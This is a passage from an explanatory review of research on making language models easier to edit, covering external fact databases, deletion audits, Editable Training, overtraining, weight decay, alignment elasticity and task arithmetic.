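The name appears twice in the training text, and the training loss skips the first copy:

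L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The model still has to predict the second copy, but it can do that by copying the first, so it gains little from memorizing the name. It does have to learn when to start a lookup and which entity and relation to write.

When the finished model writes a lookup, a separate program compares it with the database entries, using vectors that represent their meaning. The program inserts the value of the closest entry, and the model continues from there. If no entry reaches a similarity of 0.6, the program inserts the word "unknown".

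Changing the entry doesn't change the weights, so it can't disturb other facts through overlapping keys, as a ROME edit does. The remaining side effects come from how lookups are matched to entries. A question about 2015 might lead to a lookup for (Apple, Chief Executive in 2015). If the database has no such entry, the closest match could be the one the developer just changed, and the model would name Ternus.

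An edit can also miss copies of the fact. The database has 8.5 million different relation names, so it probably stores many facts under several of them, such as "Chief Executive" and "CEO".

### The difference from adding retrieval

A more common way to give a model outside facts is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages in the prompt. Like any prompt, a retrieved passage that names Ternus leaves the old fact in the weights, so the model can still answer "Cook" if the search finds nothing useful. A limited memory model should not have the old answer in its weights.

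Zhao and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two systems, using models with 355 million parameters, but didn't test changing the same fact in both. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, their model scored 52.0% and GPT-2 with retrieval scored 37.5%. On T-REx, which tests the completion of factual statements, their model scored 58.7% and GPT-2 with retrieval scored 75.8%, probably because the statements come from Wikipedia and a search can find them word for word.

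A lookup doesn't guarantee that the model will use the result. An earlier version of the work, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), includes a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura. The model looked up the year Itakura joined a club, received the club's name instead, and wrote "2013". Ignoring the name was sensible, but the year must have come from the weights or a guess.

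### Accuracy, language and forgetting

The researchers trained each model twice on the same Wikipedia text, once with lookups and once without. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the standard model and the second for the limited memory model. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The last column gives the average score on five tests of language understanding and common sense.

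| Model | FactScore | T-REx (%) | PopQA (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124M | 10.7 / 20.6 | 41.2 / 54.6 | 18.5 / 49.9 | 36.3 / 37.0 |
| Llama 2 style, 176M | 10.1 / 30.6 | 46.3 / 54.1 | 24.6 / 49.6 | 36.7 / 37.2 |
| GPT-2 style, 355M | 14.4 / 23.9 | 44.9 / 58.7 | 21.4 / 52.0 | 37.7 / 37.7 |
| Llama 2 style, 382M | 14.0 / 31.9 | 52.0 / 58.1 | 22.7 / 50.8 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

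The gains in accuracy are large, and the biggest limited memory model comes close to Llama 2 7B on FactScore (34.0) and T-REx (60.5%). The language scores show no loss, but this is weak evidence because the model scores close to the 30.7% average expected from random guessing and so has little ability to lose.

To test forgetting, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, the benchmark from the Qwen2.5 unlearning experiments, and deleted the entries for 5% of the data. For most of this test, they fine-tuned an already trained Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters to make lookups. A statistical test then compared it with a model that had never learned the deleted facts. TOFU counts a p-value above 0.05 as success because it means the test found no significant difference between the two models.

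| Method | p-value | Score on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, nothing removed | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.60 |
| NPO, an unlearning method that retrains the weights | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Deleted entries, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Deleted entries, the 382M model pretrained with lookups | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Deleting the entries caused no further loss on other material, whereas NPO lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.45. The scores of 0.55 and 0.60 are only roughly comparable, because part of the score uses probabilities that can't be compared directly between the two kinds of model. TOFU is also an easy case for this design because its people are fictitious, so the model saw facts about them only in text that already had lookups. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, and some of those mentions will have no lookup.

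### Searching with the model's own activations

The relational database can hold only facts that fit its format, and a lookup can fail if the model words it badly. The successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes both restrictions. Its database stores short spans of text, each with a vector as its key. When the model produces a marker that opens a lookup, its last-layer activation at that position becomes the search query. The program finds the closest key and inserts the text stored with it.

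The model has to learn vectors that find the right text. For each marked span, another model writes a question that the span answers. Training then makes the activation f at the lookup similar to the activation q for its own question, and less similar to the activations for other questions in the batch. It does so by raising

exp(f · q/τ) / Σ exp(f · qₖ/τ)

where the sum covers every question in the batch and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. A second term does the same from question to lookup.

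Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt the relational version with better data to compare the designs on the same architecture. These are the results for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

| Test | Standard | Relational | Continuous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| PopQA (%) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified, hard short questions (%) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |
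| T-REx (%) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |
| Language average (%) | 41.8 | 42.1 | 40.6 |

At 135 million parameters the pattern was similar, except that the relational version did better on T-REx (42.9% against 40.5%). The small drop in language ability at 360 million parameters disappeared when the researchers trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. In that test, the continuous version averaged 55.1% and the standard model 55.0%.

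Searching with activations accounts for much of the gain. A variant trained on the same annotated web text, but made to write each search as a question, scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7% for continuous search, and took 13 times as long to form each query.

Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, but this is weak evidence about the models themselves because the benchmark is designed to measure what a model knows without looking anything up. Ordinary retrieval is a fairer comparison. When added to the standard model trained on web text, it scored higher than continuous search on TriviaQA and T-REx but lower on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. The case for this design therefore depends more on control over facts than on accuracy.

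The new format may make that control harder to use. Every marked span becomes its own entry, about 240 million of them for Wikipedia alone, and no entry has a relation name to search by. "Tim Cook" could be the value of thousands of entries. A developer would have to find the ones that answer a question about who runs Apple now and leave the others unchanged.

An edit also has no effect if the model doesn't find the changed entry. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the continuous version got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it retrieved text without the answer, in 12 it never looked up the right thing, and in one it retrieved the answer but didn't use it.

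### What survives a deletion

If the model still answers correctly after an entry is deleted, the answer could come from the weights or from another entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026) distinguish these two sources in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* by testing the 382-million-parameter relational model under three conditions.

| Condition | The fact's entries | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
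| Full | Present | On |
| Deleted, lookups on | Deleted | On |
| Deleted, lookups off | Deleted | Off |

Before each test, the researchers deleted the fact's main entry and any others that stated it under a known alias. They counted a correct answer with lookups off as leakage from the weights. If the answer was correct only with lookups on, another entry must have supplied it.

The audit covers 2,038 facts, each asked in six ways, for 12,228 tests. Some facts came from the released database. The rest came from small databases about countries, politicians and sports, which Raeesi and Roed built in four versions. The base version has one plain entry per fact, and the alias version stores facts under alternative names. The collision version adds similar entries with different answers, and the noise version adds entries that lead to the same answer by another route.

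With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 14 times. Nearly all the surviving answers came from other entries.

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion (%) | After as a share of before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 46 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Base | 33 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Alias | 33 | 6.2 | 19 |
| Collision | 46 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Noise | 33 | 13.6 | 41 |

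In one noise example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, but the model retrieved an entry for the seat of the US government and still answered "Washington, D.C." The wording of the question mattered much less than the database. Across the six prompt styles, between 6.1 and 9.9% of answers survived.

Three of the twelve test databases, including the noise version for politicians, skew the averages because they gave almost no correct answers even before deletion. Leaving out the politicians raises the figure for noise from 13.6% to about 21%. For countries alone, between 23 and 46% of answers survived, depending on the prompt.

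However, the audit used a looser search than the original design. When no entry reached the similarity threshold, the program returned the closest one anyway, while the original inserts "unknown". This probably let more answers survive than a stricter search would have.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that whoever runs the database determines how complete a deletion is. They suggest storing aliases and paraphrases as pointers to a single record. That would also help with corrections, because a developer could correct a fact by changing one record.

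### Whether leakage grows with size

The 0.11% figure understates how much knowledge the weights hold. The audit's settings pushed the model to make a lookup, and in its example of leakage, the search returned "unknown" when lookups were off. After reading "unknown", a model may well fail to give an answer it could otherwise have produced. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database for the same 382-million-parameter model, it still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements.

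The next table gives T-REx scores for every size they tested, and for the continuous version with its lookup markers blocked.

| Model | Standard (%) | Limited memory, no database (%) | Share of the standard score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational, 124M | 41.2 | 32.0 | 78 |
| Relational, 176M | 46.3 | 34.9 | 75 |
| Relational, 355M | 44.9 | 36.4 | 81 |
| Relational, 382M | 52.0 | 38.5 | 74 |
| Continuous, 135M | 38.2 | 21.7 | 57 |
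| Continuous, 360M | 46.3 | 27.4 | 59 |

Larger models complete more statements without the database, but standard models improve at about the same rate, so the share shows no clear trend. Some of these answers must also be guesses. One statement says that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian ____, and a model can fill in "actor" without any information about Sahni. The other tests are also inconclusive. When the continuous model was scaled from 135 to 360 million parameters, its score without the database rose from 4.7 to 6.0% on TriviaQA but fell from 15.4 to 13.5% on PopQA.

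No one has measured leakage in a model of this kind above 382 million parameters, but there is reason to expect it in larger ones. When Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations on 25 Wikipedia articles, 19 of 723 facts (2.6%) were unmarked. If the misses are independent, a fact mentioned 1,000 times in the training text will appear about 26 times without a lookup, and the model will learn from those mentions in the ordinary way. Larger models usually need fewer repetitions to memorize something, so the same annotation errors could leak more facts into them. Common facts are most at risk, and they are also the ones people most often want to update. Researchers could test this by adding invented, unguessable facts to the pretraining text, leaving a known share of them unmarked, and training models of several sizes.

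### Edits that a database can't make

Zhao and colleagues designed the database for facts about particular people, places and things. It has no entries for skills such as arithmetic or dispositions such as honesty or a tendency to flatter, so a developer who wants to change these still has to edit the weights or activations. The same is true of much dangerous knowledge. Deleting entries could remove the name of a virus's host, but the ability to plan an experiment would stay in the weights. The continuous version accepts any short span of text, but its annotators mark only the narrowest span that answers a factual question.

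The design can only partly handle facts that follow from an edit, which ordinary weight editors also handle badly. To say where Apple's chief executive went to university, the model could look up the chief executive, receive "John Ternus", and then look up Ternus's university. This would give the right answer after a single edit only if the model makes both lookups in order. The 2025 version of the paper puts such multi-step reasoning outside the design's scope, and the audit doesn't test it.

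Some facts that depend on an edited entry have entries of their own. After the edit to Apple, an entry such as (Tim Cook, Occupation) → chief executive of Apple would remain, and the model would repeat it when asked about Cook. A program could search for entries that contradict the new one, but the database doesn't record what follows from a change, so the program would have to work that out.

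## Training choices that keep weights easy to change

When a change can't be made through a database, the damage from editing the weights instead depends partly on how the developer trained the network, even if its architecture is standard. Researchers have tested some training choices by editing the trained model, and others only by fine-tuning it.

### Practising edits during training

In Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues make a trial edit at every training step and penalize the network if the edit fails or disturbs other outputs. For an input x and a new answer y*, they define

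l(θ) = max log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y* | x, θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and the maximum is over every possible answer y. This is zero if y* is already the top answer and positive otherwise. To make the edit, they repeat an ordinary gradient step, θ → θ − α∇l(θ), until l reaches zero or they have taken k steps. If θₑ is the result, the full training objective is

L(task) + c₁ max(0, l(θₑ)) + c₂ KL(θ, θₑ)

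The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is positive only if the edit hasn't worked after k steps. The third is the average KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the edit, so it measures locality. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the second and third terms.

To reduce these terms, training has to work out how a change to the weights before the edit would affect the weights after it. With a single weight and a single step, θₑ = θ − αl′(θ). If J is a penalty on the edited weight, the chain rule gives

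dJ(θₑ)/dθ = J′(θₑ) × (1 − αl″(θ))

The second derivative l″ measures how quickly the editing gradient changes. Training can therefore look for weights from which a gradient step gives a good result. Each extra editing step adds another second-derivative factor, and the computer must keep the intermediate results of every step in memory.

Sinitsin and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each giving a random label to one test image. An edit changed the test error by an average of 1.77 percentage points in an ordinary network and 0.86 points in one with Editable Training. The two networks had almost the same error before editing (6.30% and 6.31%, respectively). Raising c₂ tenfold cut the average change to 0.65 points but raised the error before editing to 7.19%.

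A better editing method also reduces side effects in an ordinary network. Plain gradient descent had a side effect of 3.8 points, compared with 1.77 for a variant that rescales each weight's step. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights lowered the side effect to 1.24, though about 2% of those edits failed. Editable Training's side effect was about a third lower than that 1.24 baseline.

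The researchers also fine-tuned two already trained classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. When they edited existing layers, the side effect fell only from 3.89 to 3.78 points in one network and from 5.20 to 4.47 in the other. The big improvements came from adding a new layer and editing only that. With the extra layer, the side effect fell from 2.80 points without practice edits in training to 0.57 with them in one network, and from 1.67 to 0.96 in the other. Most of the benefit at this scale therefore depended on a small change to the architecture.

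The paper's closest test to a language model used a transformer that translates German into English. An edit changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by 0.76 points in the ordinarily trained model and by 0.35 points in the model trained with Editable Training. The two models translated equally well before editing.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) objects that the method needs too much computation for very large models, where fast edits are most useful. Even on CIFAR-10, it made training about 2.5 times slower. The paper's editor, MEND, leaves the model as it is and trains small networks to improve the gradient used for editing. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, so for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix MEND transforms 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. It also needs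 no second derivatives. One graphics processor can train the editing networks in less than a day, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters. A developer has to repeat either method for each new model, but repeating MEND takes much less computation.

### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, compares versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the longer-trained version scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. Its performance was roughly the same as that of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

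The researchers propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. The OLMo versions came from one training run, so their learning rates differed when they were saved. To remove that difference, the researchers trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. Then they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its predictions. With enough noise, the longest-trained models became worse than those trained for less time. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

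A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also exposes that feature to noise, which adds 2dγ²σ of damage for a network of width d and noise of size γ. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 and adds only 0.1 of damage, so it is worthwhile. Learning a feature of strength 0.05 lowers the error by 0.0025 but adds 0.005 of damage, twice the gain. Later training consists mostly of learning such weak features.

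OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so increasing a model's size may not carry the same risk as training it on more data. But 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the 1B model and only about 430 for the 7B model. If the decline depends on that ratio, it would begin at about 17.5 trillion tokens for a 7B model, compared with about 2.5 trillion for the 1B model. Developers already train on a similar scale, with Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens.

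In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace the fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Smaller steps let a model settle where the loss curves more sharply. Near a minimum with curvature s, moving the weights a distance δ raises the loss by about sδ²/2, so doubling the curvature doubles the increase in loss from the same change. This may not be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, although the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

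How a developer changes the weights also matters. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models to the same loss on new data, lower learning rates preserved more of the models' general ability. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage to heavily trained models when fine-tuning shifts gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one, or includes some pretraining text. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) supports the basic finding, since longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable under fine-tuning.

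These results predict that editing a heavily trained model will cause worse side effects, but none of the studies made a targeted edit. Random noise changes every weight, whereas ROME changes one matrix and avoids the most commonly used keys. OLMo's saved versions are public, so researchers could make the same ROME edits to the versions from 1.5, 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens and compare the side effects.

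### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step:

θ → θ − γλθ

where γ is now the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, usually 0.1. Developers tend to choose the λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues, asks which value gives the best model after fine-tuning. They pretrained five groups of models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on tasks that included six sets of reasoning problems.

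| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 style, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 style, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 style, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 style, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 style, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the pretraining loss was 2.6088 with λ at 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, yet the two models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. In the largest model, however, the same λ was best for both pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning. The researchers tried only a few values, so this may be a coincidence, but they caution that a lower pretraining loss may matter more in very large or heavily trained models.

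Han and colleagues looked for reasons inside their models. With stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could read a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the activations, and the matrices that control attention became simpler. Less overlap between features might be another reason, because strong decay made Liu, Liu and Gore's toy networks keep fewer features, but nobody has checked this in Han and colleagues' models.

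Plasticity differs from editability, though. Han and colleagues measured how well a model learned the new task, but not what it lost elsewhere. A model that learns new behaviour easily may also lose old behaviour easily, which is how Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models. Stronger decay could therefore improve efficacy but harm locality.

### Returning to old behaviour

An edit also has to survive later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour. In the paper's theory, a model is a compressed copy of all its training data, and when new data disturbs it, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety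 data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers take as evidence that moving a model back to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. This evidence is fairly weak because some of the gaps were tiny and the loss also depends on how predictable the target text is.

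A second experiment is more relevant to model size. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desirable behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had trained on more of the desirable examples got worse faster at first. The initial decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had trained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion).

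Ji and colleagues interpret the steeper fall as a stronger pull towards pretraining. But a larger model might simply learn faster from any small set of examples, including bad ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train the models towards a behaviour that is equally far from both the desirable one and the pretrained one. If larger models moved just as fast in that direction, elasticity would not be the explanation. Ji and colleagues also did not edit particular weights, and they leave it to future work to measure whether elasticity grows with parameter count.

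### Weight changes that add without interfering

Fine-tuning a model on a task changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁, and the difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is called a task vector. Adding τ to the original weights gives the model the new ability, and subtracting it can remove an ability the model already had. In task arithmetic, a developer adds several task vectors at once and hopes they don't interfere.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the condition under which this works, which they call weight disentanglement. Let each task t have its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no input in two sets. For every choice of strengths αₜ within some range,

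f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets

When several edits made at once are perfectly local, each task's vector changes the model's output only on inputs from that task, and inputs from outside these tasks get the original output. To measure how far a model falls short of this, the researchers take two tasks and count how often adding the second task's vector changes a prediction on the first, and vice versa.

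They found that models come closer to this ideal when fine-tuning uses a linear approximation of the network:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

In a linearized model, the effects of different task vectors add exactly. One task's vector doesn't change the output for an input from another task if its dot product with the model's gradient at that input is zero, much as a ROME edit doesn't change a fact whose key doesn't overlap with the edited fact's key. Linearity alone doesn't make those dot products zero, so the improvement also depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

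The tests used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and eight image tasks such as recognizing traffic signs. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks after adding all the task vectors, and on the target task after subtracting its vector. For removal, lower target accuracy is better, and the model had to keep at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | Add, ordinary (%) | Add, linearized (%) | Remove, ordinary (%) | Remove, linearized (%) |
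|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Linearized fine-tuning gained up to 5.8 points when adding tasks and 13.1 when removing one. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say the advantage shrinks as models grow, partly because larger models are already better disentangled. The figures support this only loosely. The largest model gained least from addition, but it gained more from removal (10.1 points) than ViT-B/16 did (7.9). The other two models are also about the same size and differ mainly in how finely they divide an image.

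Linearized fine-tuning can double memory use and take two to three times as long, according to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. Their cheaper method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, the penalty is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

summed over the layers. It is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular and have length 1. Two tasks could still have identical updates and both satisfy this, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that they stay apart. In the researchers' measurements, however, the vectors for different tasks did become less similar.

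On ViT-L/14, OrthoReg raised accuracy after addition from 84.1 to 88.2% and lowered accuracy on removed tasks from 18.1 to 16.3%. Linearized fine-tuning alone was much better at removal, lowering accuracy on those tasks to 8.4%. Liu, Yin and colleagues also report that the combined model kept 100% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, up from 89%, and interpret this as the near disappearance of interference. But those percentages imply that the separate models' own accuracy fell from roughly 94 to 88%, so part of the apparent improvement comes from comparing the combined model with weaker specialists.

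Some interference can also be removed after fine-tuning, when models are combined. Crisostomi (2026) shows in *Model Merging* that a task vector's effect on each layer lies mostly in a few directions, and uses those directions to reduce the interference.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to editing a language model's behaviour. The definition requires tasks with separate inputs, which suits traffic signs and handwritten digits. Honesty and politeness apply to nearly every conversation, so a developer who wants to change one without the other would need a different definition.

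### Before or after pretraining

Linearized fine-tuning and OrthoReg change only the training after pretraining. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, makes a broader case for working at that stage. It expects most of the early benefit from shaping a model's internals to come from post-training. By then, the model has formed most of its representations, so the tools have more of them to work with.

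Goodfire gives the example of texts that solve arithmetic problems in pirate speech. Ordinary training on them would improve the model's arithmetic and make it talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the training gradient into SAE features, so that a developer can see both changes and choose to keep only the improvement in arithmetic. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the style in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but gives no results for this example.

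Task arithmetic provides some support for Goodfire's view. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, ViT-B/32 reached 48.5% on single tasks but only 5.5%, about chance, when they added the task vectors together. Pretraining had created the separation that makes such edits possible. Working on a finished model also takes less compute. Sinitsin and colleagues' ImageNet fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on one graphics card, and Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in a finished 7-billion-parameter model.

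However, the results on overtraining and weight decay show that pretraining affects how well later changes work, and what a model reads early can matter too. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that mixing post-training data into the pretraining of a 135-million-parameter model helped it keep the resulting abilities through later fine-tuning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with up to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. They ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that had read English from the start. They had also read less English, but the researchers report that training largely converged in each half.

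The best training stage for an edit probably depends on the edit. Post-training seems reasonable for a change of style, which draws on concepts the model already has. It looks worse for removing dangerous knowledge, since retraining in Shilov and colleagues' tests reversed standard unlearning much faster than it reversed a removal planned during pretraining. Goodfire doesn't yet know how well its methods will work as models grow. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, changes made in post-training will be easier to undo in larger models.
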